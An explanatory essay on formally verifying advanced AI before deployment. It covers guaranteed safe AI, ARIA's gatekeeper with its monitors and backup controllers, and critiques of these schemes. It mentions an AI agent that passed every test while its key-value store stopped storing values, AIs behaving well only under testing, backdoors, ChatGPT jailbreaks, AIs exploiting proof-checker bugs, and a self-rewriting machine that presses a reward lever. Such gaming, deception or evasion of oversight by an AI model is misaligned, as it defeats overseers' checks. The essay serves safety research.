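# Formal verification of advanced AI before deployment: what proofs can establish and how standards could use them

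## What it means to prove something about an AI system

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a written specification in every case the specification covers. Chip designers use it routinely, and programmers have used it on a few critical pieces of software, such as the core of an operating system. More recently, researchers have applied it to neural networks. Some of them now propose that general-purpose AI, which can write, plan and act across many tasks, should pass this sort of check on its theoretical basis and behaviour before deployment, and that technical standards should require it.

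Nobody can formally verify an advanced AI system today. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a research agenda from a conference of AI scientists, developers and officials, says that formal verification gives "a 100% guarantee given specified assumptions", but that current methods cannot support strong assurances about the most advanced systems. NIST's *Outline* (2025), a plan for a testing standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, says that formal verification of large models is "not generally achievable". The dispute is therefore about what proofs might establish later and how useful they would be. To follow it, a reader needs to know what a proof about a machine establishes, which the example of a thermostat can show.

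### Three inputs and three answers

Verification starts from a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property that the two together should have.

Suppose a thermostat reads a room's temperature once a minute. It switches the heater on below 19 °C, switches it off above 21 °C, and leaves it as it was in between. That rule is the model of the system. For the environment, we assume the room warms by 0.1 to 0.5 °C a minute with the heater on and cools by 0.1 to 0.5 °C a minute with it off. The property is that a room that starts between 18 and 22 °C never leaves that range.

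The proof takes three cases:

- From 18 up to 19 °C, the heater is on. A minute later the room is somewhere between 18.1 and 19.5.
- From 19 to 21 °C, the heater may be on or off. The room moves by at most half a degree, so it ends between 18.5 and 21.5.
- Above 21 and up to 22 °C, the heater is off, and the room ends between 20.5 and 21.9.

In every case, the temperature ends the minute inside the range where it began, so the same argument applies to every later minute. Three lines of arithmetic therefore cover infinitely many temperatures over unlimited time.

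Now suppose someone may open a window, so we change the environment model to let the room lose up to 2 degrees a minute. The property then fails, and a verifier (the program that tries to prove or refute it) can produce a counterexample, which is a run that violates the property. For example, the room could start at 19.5 °C with the heater off and fall to 17.5 °C in a minute.

The remaining answer is "unknown". In the closed-window example, suppose a cruder verifier tracks the range of possible temperatures but not whether the heater is on. It can only work out that a room between 18 and 22 °C might move half a degree either way, which gives a range from 17.5 to 22.5 °C. No real run of this thermostat reaches those extremes, but the verifier cannot rule them out, so it has to stop without a verdict.

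For neural networks the scheme usually takes a compact form. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write it as

∀x: P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x))

where f is the network, P is a condition on its inputs and Q a condition on its outputs. "For every reading below 17 °C, the heater goes on" is a property of this form. It concerns single decisions, and the environment has shrunk to the condition P. To get from there to a claim about the temperature of the room takes more proofs, which Cordeiro and colleagues arrange as a chain. One shows that the network has its property. Another carries this over to the network together with the code that turns real quantities into numbers and back, and a last one carries it over to the whole program. The middle step is less trivial than it looks. If a switch has the positions "no" and "yes", and the network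 receives them as 0 and 1, a verifier will commonly treat every number between 0 and 1 as a possible input, including 0.97, which means nothing.

### Verification, validation and testing

The *Singapore Consensus* uses an old engineering formula to distinguish verification ("did I build the system right?") from validation ("did I build the right system?"). The proof above settles the first question for the thermostat, given its assumptions. It does not show whether 18 to 22 °C is a sensible range, and for a wine cellar it is a bad one. As NIST points out, validation requires knowledge of the user and the intended use, while verification against a given specification does not.

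Testing can serve either purpose. If a tester ran the thermostat from a thousand different starting temperatures and saw no failure, that would be decent evidence, but the thermostat could still fail from a temperature the tester hadn't tried. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof of correctness, say that proof can establish the absence of bugs, while testing can only establish their presence.

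In both the *Singapore Consensus* and the NIST outline, "verification" is broader than proof. The *Singapore Consensus* uses the term for any qualitative or quantitative justification that a system meets its specification. If a document calls for developers to "verify" an AI system, a good set of tests may therefore be enough.

### Sound, complete, and worth trusting

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the two standard criteria for a verifier. A verifier is sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true.

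Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone. A verifier that always answers "unknown" is sound. A program that tests for counterexamples and answers "true" whenever it finds none is complete, as Szász and colleagues observe, because a true property has no counterexamples. For safety, soundness is the one to insist on, since an unsound verifier can pass a dangerous system, while an incomplete one only fails to pass some good ones. The crude thermostat verifier was sound but incomplete, as are many neural network verifiers, because both compute bounds that are guaranteed to contain the true outputs but may be too loose to prove anything. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining the outputs of neural networks, describes this inconclusive result as a "don't know" state.

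Even if a verifier's method is sound, the verifier itself is a program, usually a big one, and may have bugs. Researchers therefore want proof certificates, which are records of proofs that a small, independent program can check. For the thermostat, the certificate would be the list of three cases. Finding that proof took some insight, because someone had to choose to split the range at 19 and 21 °C, but the checker only has to redo three sums. A claim that no counterexample exists needs a certificate, whereas anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the system on that input.

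Proofs about neural networks can get long. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) shorten them by removing facts that the verifier learned but did not need. Their best method shrank the proofs by 37% to 82% but made verification 7% to 20% slower. The program that checks the proofs must also be correct. One early checker for network proofs was ordinary C++ code, which could have bugs just as the verifier could. According to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025), researchers responded by building the first checker in the field with its own proof of correctness. Cordeiro and colleagues note that exact arithmetic makes this checker slower.

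With a good checker, it doesn't matter who or what found a proof. A language model can write one, and the checker can accept or reject it on its merits. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), a paper on the security of AI agents, similarly allows AI to help produce formal evidence but requires that other parties be able to inspect it independently.

A proof's trusted base is everything that must be right for the proof to mean what it appears to mean: the checker, the hardware, the specification and the assumptions. The seL4 developers publish theirs in *What the Proofs Assume*, which lists about 340 lines of assembly code in the version for ARM chips, about 1,200 lines of start-up code, and hardware that works as described, among other things. They regard the list as a strength, and they have a point, since anyone who doubts the kernel has a short list of places to look instead of many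 thousands of lines of code.

A trusted base can still contain bugs. The blog post *who watches the watchers* (2026) describes an attack on lean-zip, a compression program with a correctness proof in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer checks. Automated testing with malformed files found two bugs. One was a memory error in the software that runs every Lean program, which a 156-byte file could trigger. The other was in lean-zip's archive reader, which did not check a size field before using it, so a malicious file could crash the program.

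### Programs that nobody wrote

A small neural network could replace the thermostat's rule, trained on two winters of records of when the householders turned their heating on and off by hand. The network is a learned model, which means that its behaviour comes from training on data rather than from a programmer.

The network is easy to study in one way, because its file lists every weight (the numbers that training adjusts) and the output follows from the weights and the input by arithmetic. But nobody has written down what any weight is for. In the hand-written rule, the number 19 is there because somebody wanted the heater on below 19 °C, and a reader can check whether the line does that. Proofs about ordinary software rely heavily on knowing what each piece is meant to do. For the network, people in practice state properties of the whole, in terms of its inputs and outputs.

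The most common property to prove is local robustness, which means that the network's answer stays the same for all small changes to one given input. If the householders turned the heating on at 18.3 °C, the network should turn it on for every reading within, say, a tenth of a degree of that. Cordeiro and colleagues write that a network cannot learn this from data alone, because the property concerns inputs that are not in the data.

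Engineers can sometimes write more meaningful specifications by hand, as the designers of ACAS Xu, a family of networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, did with nine properties. One requires that the network not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. The designers could write this rule because the inputs were distances, angles and speeds. Nobody can write a comparable rule for which grids of pixels show a pedestrian. The set of images that a pedestrian detector will receive in use has no precise definition either, so specifications usually substitute small regions around the training examples.

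### Three things that "verifying the theoretical basis" can mean

The demand that AI should have a verified theoretical basis is ambiguous, and the readings differ a great deal in what they would buy.

Proving something about an AI system may mean proving a theorem about an idealised agent. The *Singapore Consensus* includes research of this kind, on how ideal agents would reason about games and ethics, and on whether a goal-directed agent would have reason to interfere with its own shutdown. For a thermostat, such a theorem might be that a controller with perfect knowledge of the room's physics and unlimited time to calculate stays closer to the target temperature than any other controller. The theorem may well be true, but no real thermostat is such a controller. It becomes relevant to a real thermostat when somebody also shows how close that thermostat comes to the ideal.

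It may also refer to guarantees for a training method. Cordeiro and colleagues list several that researchers have formalised in Coq, another proof-checking system. One is a proof that training converges for a single-layer perceptron, about the simplest kind of neural network, and another bounds how well a trained network will generalise to new data. For the thermostat, one might prove that, with 99% confidence, a network trained in this way on enough recorded days will choose wrongly on fewer than 5% of future days, provided that future days resemble the recorded ones. This statistical guarantee applies before anyone has trained a network. It limits only how often the system fails, so it can hold even if the heater stays off on the coldest night of the decade.

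Finally, a proof may concern one trained system. For example, it may show that a network with particular weights turns the heater on for every reading below 17 °C. Such a proof holds for each reading, not just on average, and doesn't depend on future days resembling past ones. But if the owner retrains the network, the proof no longer applies, and someone has to run the verifier again.

If a standard calls for a "verified theoretical basis" without specifying which of these is required, a developer could meet it with a theorem about an ideal agent that has little in common with the product.

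### What every proof leaves open

*Is the specification right?* In the words of the seL4 developers, formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". The thermostat's property mentions only temperature, so a controller could satisfy it and still turn the heater on and off every minute until a switch burns out. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that was asked to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves values and returns them on request. The agent made it six times faster and every correctness test passed, but the new program no longer stored the values. The benchmark's values were predictable, so the program regenerated them on demand. No requirement stated that a store must store what its users give it, and Krentsel and colleagues admit that they would not have thought to write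 one either. A machine-checked proof against the same requirements, under the same assumptions about the data, would have succeeded. They argue that nobody can certify that a specification captures everything people want, because people know part of what they want only when they see it violated.

A proof about a model of an AI system applies to the running system only if the two match. A verifier typically treats a network as a function on real numbers, while the deployed network runs on chips that round. Szász and colleagues give the example of computing 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ in standard double precision, rounding downwards. The result is 0 if the 1 is added before the subtraction, and 1 if it is added after. Parallel hardware may change the order of such sums from one run to the next, so a thermostat network whose output is near the threshold could leave the heater off in a case where the verifier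 proved it would switch on.

*Does the world model match the world?* The world model is the description of the environment. For the thermostat, it was a claim about how fast rooms warm and cool, which the open window made false. A world model can also become outdated, as when an owner fits a bigger radiator and invalidates the proof without changing the thermostat. Krentsel and colleagues treat this mismatch and the previous one as a single "model gap", but separating them is useful because an engineer can inspect the machine much more thoroughly than the world. The seL4 developers acknowledge that some assumptions about the physical world always remain and need checking by other means. They give the example of a cosmic ray that changes a bit in memory.

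Whether the verifier is correct is the one question that has an answer in principle. Krentsel and colleagues write that, for a fixed specification and fixed models, a sound proof closes the gap as long as the proof system and its trusted base are right. In practice, verifiers make mistakes. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports a trial of general-purpose software verifiers on 912 problems about neural-network code. Most of the verdicts were inconclusive, and 3% were wrong. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes a benchmark called SoundnessBench, which the organisers of this annual contest now include to catch such errors. Every property in it is false, and some of the counterexamples are very hard to find, so a tool that reports a proof probably has a bug. Others have begun to verify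 the verifiers themselves. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (2026) covers a central component of one verifier.

Small proof checkers have a much better reputation, but an incident in July 2026 hurt Lean's. Openwall (2026), a security site, recounts that someone published a bogus disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. Lean's kernel, the small core that checks every proof, accepted it, and so did an independent checker called Nanoda. The release notes for the repaired version of Lean (2026) explain that the kernel had a flaw that let a malicious program get any statement accepted. Nanoda did not share this flaw, but an attacker could exploit an unrelated bug in Nanoda at the same time. The notes also record a separate kernel bug that allowed a false proof, which Nanoda accepted too. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, expects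 more of this because "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels".

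## Proposals to prove general-purpose AI safe before it is deployed

Since 2023, several researchers have proposed schemes for proving a powerful AI system safe before deployment. Nobody has built one for a general-purpose system, so the case for these schemes is that the result would be safe if people could build the parts and the parts worked as described.

Proponents have used "safe" to make two different claims. The stronger claim is that a system will do no harm in the world. The weaker claim is that, according to a stated model of the world, the probability of a specified kind of harm is below a specified number. An objection that refutes the stronger claim may not refute the weaker one.

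### Provably safe systems

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the boldest of these proposals. They argue that humanity can live safely with artificial general intelligence (AGI) if developers build it to provably satisfy human-specified requirements. They expect this to become feasible soon and call it the only path that guarantees control. In their view, anyone who wants to be sure that an AGI never lies, escapes or invents bioweapons must include these limits in the requirements and refuse to run any version that doesn't provably meet them.

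Tegmark and Omohundro suggest having an AI write ordinary code for a task, or using mechanistic interpretability (the study of how a network computes its outputs) to extract the algorithm a network has learned and rewrite it as code. The verifier would then work only on the code, because they mostly want to avoid proving theorems about the inside of a giant neural network. An AI would also search for the proof, which a program of a few hundred lines would check.

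They also want proofs about hardware, since attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the chips. Each simple sensor, memory device and processor would have a physics-based proof that it meets its specification, and engineers would build larger systems from these parts. They suggest products such as DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, AI chips that provably stop working outside a permitted area, and sensors that erase their cryptographic keys when someone tampers with them.

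Omohundro has since explained that he considers proof indispensable because a complex system without one very likely has holes, and a powerful AI will find them. He doesn't think formal verification makes safety easy. His argument is a decent case for needing proofs, but it gives no reason to think we can get them.

### World model, specification and verifier

A year later, seventeen researchers, including Tegmark and Omohundro, set out a broader family of approaches in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). The paper defines a guaranteed safe system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on three components: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The thermostat example had all three. For an advanced AI, the world model has to cover every future effect of the system that matters to the specification, and the verifier has to provide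 a certificate that outsiders can audit.

The world model describes what happens after a system produces an output, which is usually when harm occurs. Without this model, a verifier can only relate the system's inputs to its outputs, such as a question to a piece of advice, and cannot show that nobody will come to harm by following the advice.

This description can be inexact. Where modellers cannot predict something, they can list the possibilities without assigning probabilities, and the verifier must then show that the specification holds for every possibility. The thermostat example used a model of this kind, in which the room warmed by anything from 0.1 to 0.5 °C a minute. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people the same way, with a set of possible behaviours for each person.

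The guarantee can also vary in strength. At best it is a proof that the system always meets the specification, or a sound upper bound on the probability that it won't. A weaker guarantee is an estimate that would converge on the right answer if the computation ran long enough, but that can still be badly wrong when someone uses it.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

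| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The verdict of human judges | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | A learned source of causal models, tested against human-made ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | A standard set of tests |
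| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Randomised tests built from templates |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | Logic in which neural networks represent some human concepts | Automated attacks from outside the system |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts written by AI and audited by people | Automated attacks that also use internal states |
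| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety | Sampling that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | The same, with likely failures first |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains uncovered |
| 9 | | | A sound bound on the probability of failure, possibly zero |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof that people can read |

For strong guarantees, they say, the verifier must reach level 8 or higher.

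The scale measures rigour and is a poor guide to how much anyone has proved. For example, a developer might prove that a thermostat's network switches the heater on for every reading below 17 °C. This property holds in any possible world, so it qualifies for level 5 in the first column, but proving it doesn't show whether the room gets warm. A developer can therefore reach a higher level in that column by choosing a less ambitious property.

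### The case against relying on tests

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in a dangerous system. Testers may miss problems. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. In an extreme case, someone could plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger.

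Tests also support conclusions only about conditions like those tested. If an autonomous car drives a million miles without needing its human driver, its failure rate on similar roads is probably below one per million miles, and below about three per million at 95% confidence. But other drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they get used to them, and the estimate would then no longer apply. An advanced AI might recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then. An attacker will also look for inputs that the testers left out.

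This criticism of tests seems right to me, and models do have one advantage over them. A modeller can include aggressive drivers before any exist, whereas a tester can only record the drivers already on the road. But the modeller has to think of including them, so a proof also depends on an assumption about future conditions.

The paper's historical example supports its case less well. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a deeper theory of civil engineering later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. This is good evidence for having a theory but weaker evidence for formal proof, because bridge builders achieved their record without proving that any bridge would stay up. Dalrymple and colleagues want tests to continue, as part of a portfolio in which methods that need few resources are available now and stronger guarantees come later.

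### A gatekeeper for an electricity grid

The most detailed plan for putting this into practice came from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple, who directed a programme there, proposed a "gatekeeper" in its first thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2024). This AI system would work out the consequences of another AI's actions and keep it within agreed limits. One possible application he gave was balancing an electricity grid, where operators must continually match supply to demand.

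Grid engineers, with help from AI assistants, would first write a formal model of the generators, power lines, batteries and demand. Teams of people would audit the model, because everything that follows depends on it. Those with a stake in the grid would then agree on a specification. Dalrymple's example of a specification limits the probability that the AI injures someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. For the grid, we might also require that the probability of an overloaded line in the next 24 hours stay below one in a million.

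Next, developers would adapt a frontier model (one of the most capable general models) into a controller that is easier to verify. Whenever the verifier found a situation in which the controller broke the specification, developers would use that situation in further training. Another adapted model would search for a proof that the controller meets the specification, and a formally verified program would check the proof.

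Dalrymple lists several kinds of certificate for such proofs, including barrier certificates. A barrier certificate is a function B of the system's state with these properties:

- B(x) ≤ 0 for every state x in which the system may start
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state
- if B(x) ≤ 0 now, then B is still at most 0 after the next step, whatever the model allows to happen.

The system then starts on the safe side of the barrier and can never cross it. For the thermostat, we can take B(T) = |T − 20| − 2, which is at most 0 exactly when the temperature T is between 18 and 22 °C. The three cases of the earlier proof established the last property.

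A probabilistic version uses a function V that is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and never rises on average from one step to the next. The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most the value of V at the start. If V starts at 0.001, the risk is at most one in a thousand, provided the model is accurate. Finding such a function for a national grid may take an enormous search, which Dalrymple would have an AI do.

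The grid would still need protection after deployment. A monitor would compare incoming data with the model's predictions, and a cautious backup controller would take over if the two diverged or if verification failed. Nora Ammann, who also co-wrote the 2024 framework, describes a version of this in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025). At each step, the verifier has to show that the backup could still return the grid to safety if the more capable controller ran for another couple of steps. It does not have to show that the more capable controller is safe indefinitely.

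People have sometimes asked why a system with a guarantee should need a monitor at all. The guarantee assumes that the model is right, and the monitor looks for signs that it isn't. A footnote by Dalrymple and colleagues shows how much this matters. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a controller that is provably safe in the model is safe in the real world with probability at least

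(1 − ε)ⁿ

over n steps. Suppose the controller acts every five minutes. If ε is one in a thousand, this comes to about 75% for a single day. To get 99% for a year, ε must be below roughly one in ten million. The proof about the controller can't supply ε, which has to come from measurements and judgement about the grid.

Dalrymple said a suitable application for this approach should have a solid scientific consensus behind it, and small differences in starting conditions should not make its predictions unreliable. It should be difficult because "there's just a lot of moving parts". Power grids fit this description quite well, but most tasks people give a general-purpose assistant do not.

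He proposed to extend the approach from grids to AI in general through political agreement. If the programme showed that verified systems could be useful, governments and companies might agree to use superhuman AI only inside such systems until the most dangerous period had passed. In his simplified game-theoretic model, cooperation becomes rational if the research takes less than 15 years and meanwhile yields more than 5% of the economic value of unconstrained AI.

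### The programme changes course

ARIA never ran the full experiment. In November 2025, it stopped selecting a team for the programme's machine-learning strand, which was supposed to adapt frontier models for modelling, proof search and verifiable control. In an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and that he now thought many of the capabilities he had planned to pay for would soon arrive anyway. He already considered it more likely than not that no applicant would succeed. ARIA's chief technology officer raised the possibility of stopping immediately.

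The second version of the programme thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), followed in May under her direction. The programme has dropped its machine-learning strand and moved that strand's £18m to tools that AI agents can use to produce models, specifications and proofs at scale. Ammann also writes that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow "has become less likely". The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for the connections that power grids, water systems and air traffic control now make over the open internet. DARPA, the US military research agency, had already shown with its HACMS programme that verified software could withstand determined attackers.

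Grid control remains on the list of possible applications, but Ammann writes that a closed-form proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable "may not be tractable". She instead suggests training networks to propose certificates like the functions B and V above.

ARIA cancelled the gatekeeper work before anyone could find out whether it would succeed. The programme's original goal was to prove a bound on what an AI controller would do to a physical system. Its first goal now is to prove that AI-written software is correct, and the software being modelled is itself a formal object. Proofs about physical systems remain a later goal of Ammann's programme, which runs until the end of 2027.

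Tegmark has moved in the same direction. His talk *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025), from the same month as ARIA's pivot, promotes "vericoding", in which an AI writes code together with a proof that it is correct. He reports success rates of 82% in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean, three languages that support such proofs. His team is applying the method to the messaging app Signal. A verified messaging app would be very useful, but it is a much less ambitious goal than an AGI that provably never lies.

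### Can anyone model the physical world well enough?

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Andrew Dickson, 2024) is the most thorough critique of the original proposals. Dickson reads the proponents as promising a failure rate of 0% for AI systems in the physical world, and points out that no engineered system has been proven to achieve that. Martínez Suñé replied that this is unfair to the 2024 framework, where a specification may allow some probability of harm. Ammann likewise says the approach does not promise "100% safety". They are right about the framework, but Dickson's reading does fit Tegmark and Omohundro's paper, which lists things that an AGI must provably never do.

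Dickson's main objection is that proofs apply to symbols, while physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules. He gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a formal tool to rule out certain internal faults in the landing software. They had no proof that the rover would land safely, or even that a defective transistor would not stop the program. According to one analysis he cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of that risk.

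Ammann answers that a model can be correct without being precise. If a model predicts that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, and it does, then a proof based on that prediction is sound, even if the model can't predict the exact temperature. This is a good answer where someone can establish such a limit, as engineers routinely do for motors and boilers.

In his replies to Dickson, Omohundro argued instead that known physics already covers everything at the energies of everyday life, and that engineers have turned it into dependable design rules. The world has about five million bridges, and they rarely fall down. We could write the rules for bridges in Lean and prove that a new design follows them.

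A commenter objected that these rules work because the engineers who use them want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to collapse could probably find a design that satisfied every rule and still collapsed. I think this is the most damaging point in the exchange, because these proposals are meant to guard against an AI that might search for such gaps. Omohundro agreed that today's engineering practices would probably fail against powerful adversaries. He proposes proving designs safe against every attack available to a specified class of adversary, which again requires somebody to specify the class correctly.

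Even within software, it is easier to show that a program is secure than that it is harmless. A programmer can prove that a program never writes outside its own memory. But the program might send ordinary requests to a database on the internet and trigger an unknown bug there. To rule that out, the proof would have to cover the database and every other system the program might reach.

Dickson also objects that even with a perfect physical theory, we would need to know the initial state of the world, and we are nowhere near knowing it for living things. When scientists at Google mapped one-millionth of a human brain, they produced 1.4 petabytes of data, and the map still needed correction by hand.

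Complete data isn't always necessary, though. Omohundro mentions a weight on a spring. Its energy is

E = ½mv² + ½kx²

where m is the mass, v its speed, k the stiffness of the spring and x the distance from rest. Without friction, E stays constant, so the weight can never move further than √(2E/k) from its resting point. Anyone who knows an upper limit on the energy can therefore bound the motion forever, without knowing where the weight started or simulating anything.

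Few systems are as predictable as a spring. In a chaotic system, small initial differences grow until a sound model can rule out almost nothing. Ammann accepts this and says that the approach suits domains where the science is solid and chaotic dynamics do not dominate. With that restriction, the strong claim fails for a large part of the world, but the weaker claim still holds for many machines.

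Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing tool, argues more generally in *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024) that a proof relative to a world model hasn't solved the problem, only "moved it around a bit", because someone must still show that the model matches reality. He would rather researchers spent the time asking directly what could go wrong.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated this problem. They argue that every safety method makes assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit so that other people can challenge them. This is a benefit, but the assumptions may still be false. As the (1 − ε)ⁿ bound shows, the guarantee can be no stronger than our confidence in the model. That confidence comes largely from tests and expert opinion, the kind of evidence the framework was meant to improve on. Proof can still remove errors in the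 reasoning from model to conclusion, and there may be many of these in a complicated system.

They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out elaborate plans, sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. That may be true, but the model might exist only inside the AI, in a form nobody can read. They themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both accurate and interpretable.

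Dickson expected AI to help with proofs, but not with models of physics or biology until it was far more capable than people, which would be too late. Ammann expected AI assistants to help experts write such models much sooner, with people auditing the results. Proving does seem to have advanced quickly, judging by ARIA's change of plan and Tegmark's figures, but this is weak evidence about modelling because verifying software mostly doesn't require such models.

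### What it would mean to prove DNA synthesis safe

DNA synthesis became the standard test case for this argument, and the participants were often discussing different properties.

One property is that a given DNA sequence will not harm people. Hatfield-Dodds says that proving this would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Dickson compares the task with the state of the art in 2022, when researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and the effects of a virus can take years to appear. I don't see an answer to this objection for this property. The framework does propose this kind of verification, as one of its worked examples is an AI agent that verifies whether a sequence's "risk of harmful applications" stays below a set limit.

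Ammann proposes the narrower goal of guaranteeing that a particular virus cannot infect human cells. One would model whether any pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of a human cell could let the virus in. The model would cover only a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius, and it could err on the side of caution, though it would then reject some useful gene therapies. She admits that this is beyond current capabilities. Even if it worked, it would not cover some dangers. Dickson had already mentioned that someone might use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert a harmful sequence directly into a human cell, so the sequence would not have to get through the membrane by itself.

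Omohundro says that he and Tegmark had in mind a machine that makes only sequences on a list that a biosafety board has drawn up and cryptographically signed. He says they never meant the safety of sequences to be judged automatically. The biological objections don't undermine this proposal, because the proof concerns signatures and tamper-resistant hardware. The board must still decide which sequences are dangerous, so the proof shows only that the machine makes nothing the board hasn't approved.

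### Where this leaves general-purpose AI

Hatfield-Dodds also objects that the weights of AI models are "completely intractable to reason about". He considers even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, far too large for formal tools. Omohundro agrees that direct verification of such models is unlikely to be practical. He therefore wants a gatekeeper that doesn't restrict what the AI computes but lets an answer through only if the AI supplies a valid proof with it.

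An answer that has been proved correct might still carry a hidden message or have a side effect. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI can then either give that answer or decline, so its choice conveys at most one bit of information. If 1,024 answers were acceptable, its choice among them could convey ten bits. The proposal suits problems with precise answers, but it would not work for an essay or a business plan, which has no single correct version.

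Modelling people is an even bigger problem. Ammann says the approach is meant for AI systems that may be unsafe to talk to because they could exploit human psychology. A commenter on her post asked how anyone would construct a sound over-approximation of human psychology, or a specification that forbids exploiting it. The framework represents each person by a set of possible behaviours, which is sound only if it includes everything the person might do. For someone talking to a very persuasive AI, the set would have to include almost anything. Ammann herself writes of chatbots that natural language is so open a domain that formally specifying safety there "seems intractable".

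As their defenders now describe them, the proposals would confine a general-purpose AI to tasks where a checker can examine its output, and perhaps produce many such applications, but would not prove the AI itself safe. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that this approach could compete with using the AI directly. He also notes that a tool that only gives answers becomes an agent once someone repeatedly asks it what to do next and carries out the replies. A gatekeeper protects only the systems that people connect through it, which is presumably why Dalrymple's original plan depended on an international agreement.

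Hatfield-Dodds has a bet with one of the framework's authors on a much smaller version of the question, whether anyone can formally prove that a mechanical lock cannot be picked. He staked $10,000 against $1,000 that nobody would produce a lock with such a proof and manufacture at least three of them by the end of 2026. If the locks appear in time, experts have until the end of 2027 to pick one.

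## Theorems about idealised agents and learning methods

If a standard required AI to have a verified theoretical basis, an assessor would need a theory of general intelligence to check each system against. Two well-known candidates, both more than twenty years old, are the Gödel machine and AIXI. The Gödel machine is a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. AIXI is a mathematical description of an agent that learns and plans as well as possible in an unknown world. Learning theorists have also proved limits on how badly a trained model can do on new data, and these apply to models that people use.

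### A machine that proves its own improvements

The Gödel machine has a part that deals with its environment, which can be any ordinary learning algorithm, and a part that searches for proofs. In the design by Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, the proofs start from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's own code, whatever the designer knows about the environment, and a utility function u that scores expected future success. The search is for a new program and a proof that

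u(switch to the new program now) > u(keep the current program).

When the machine finds such a pair, it runs the new program, which may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher.

Schmidhuber proves that every such switch is globally optimal, even though the machine takes the first provable improvement it finds. A machine that keeps its current program goes on searching, so the expected value of not switching, on the right-hand side of the inequality, already accounts for any better program it might find later. A proof that switching now is better therefore also shows that it is better than waiting.

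The theorem is relative to u and the axioms. If an axiom about the environment is false, as with the thermostat and the open window, the machine can prove that a harmful rewrite is useful. Schmidhuber says the machine must also ignore improvements that it cannot prove are useful. In one of his examples, though, the proof is short. The initial program begins with a long set-up phase that earns nothing, and the axioms show that repeatedly pressing a lever earns the maximum reward. The machine can then prove that it should skip the set-up and start pressing.

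### Trusting a successor

A more interesting rewrite would produce a better Gödel machine that makes its own decisions based on proofs. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described an obstacle to this in 2013. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) work through it in a simplified model in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*. Both were at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the theory of AI safety.

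Suppose a machine reasons in a formal system T, such as standard set theory, and considers a successor that also uses T. The successor has a safe default action and departs from it only if it finds a proof in T that another action is at least as good. To approve the successor, the machine would reason as follows:

1. The successor's code shows that whatever it does will be either the default or an action that T proves to be at least as good.
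2. If T proves that an action is at least as good, then it is at least as good.
3. So the successor will always do at least as well as its default.

The problem is step 2, which needs the principle "if T proves φ, then φ is true". Löb's theorem states that T can prove this principle for a statement φ only if T proves φ. For example, if φ is the false statement 0 = 1, the principle amounts to saying that T is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. People who trust T can see that the successor is safe, but the machine can't use as a premise that whatever T proves is true, so it has to reject the successor.

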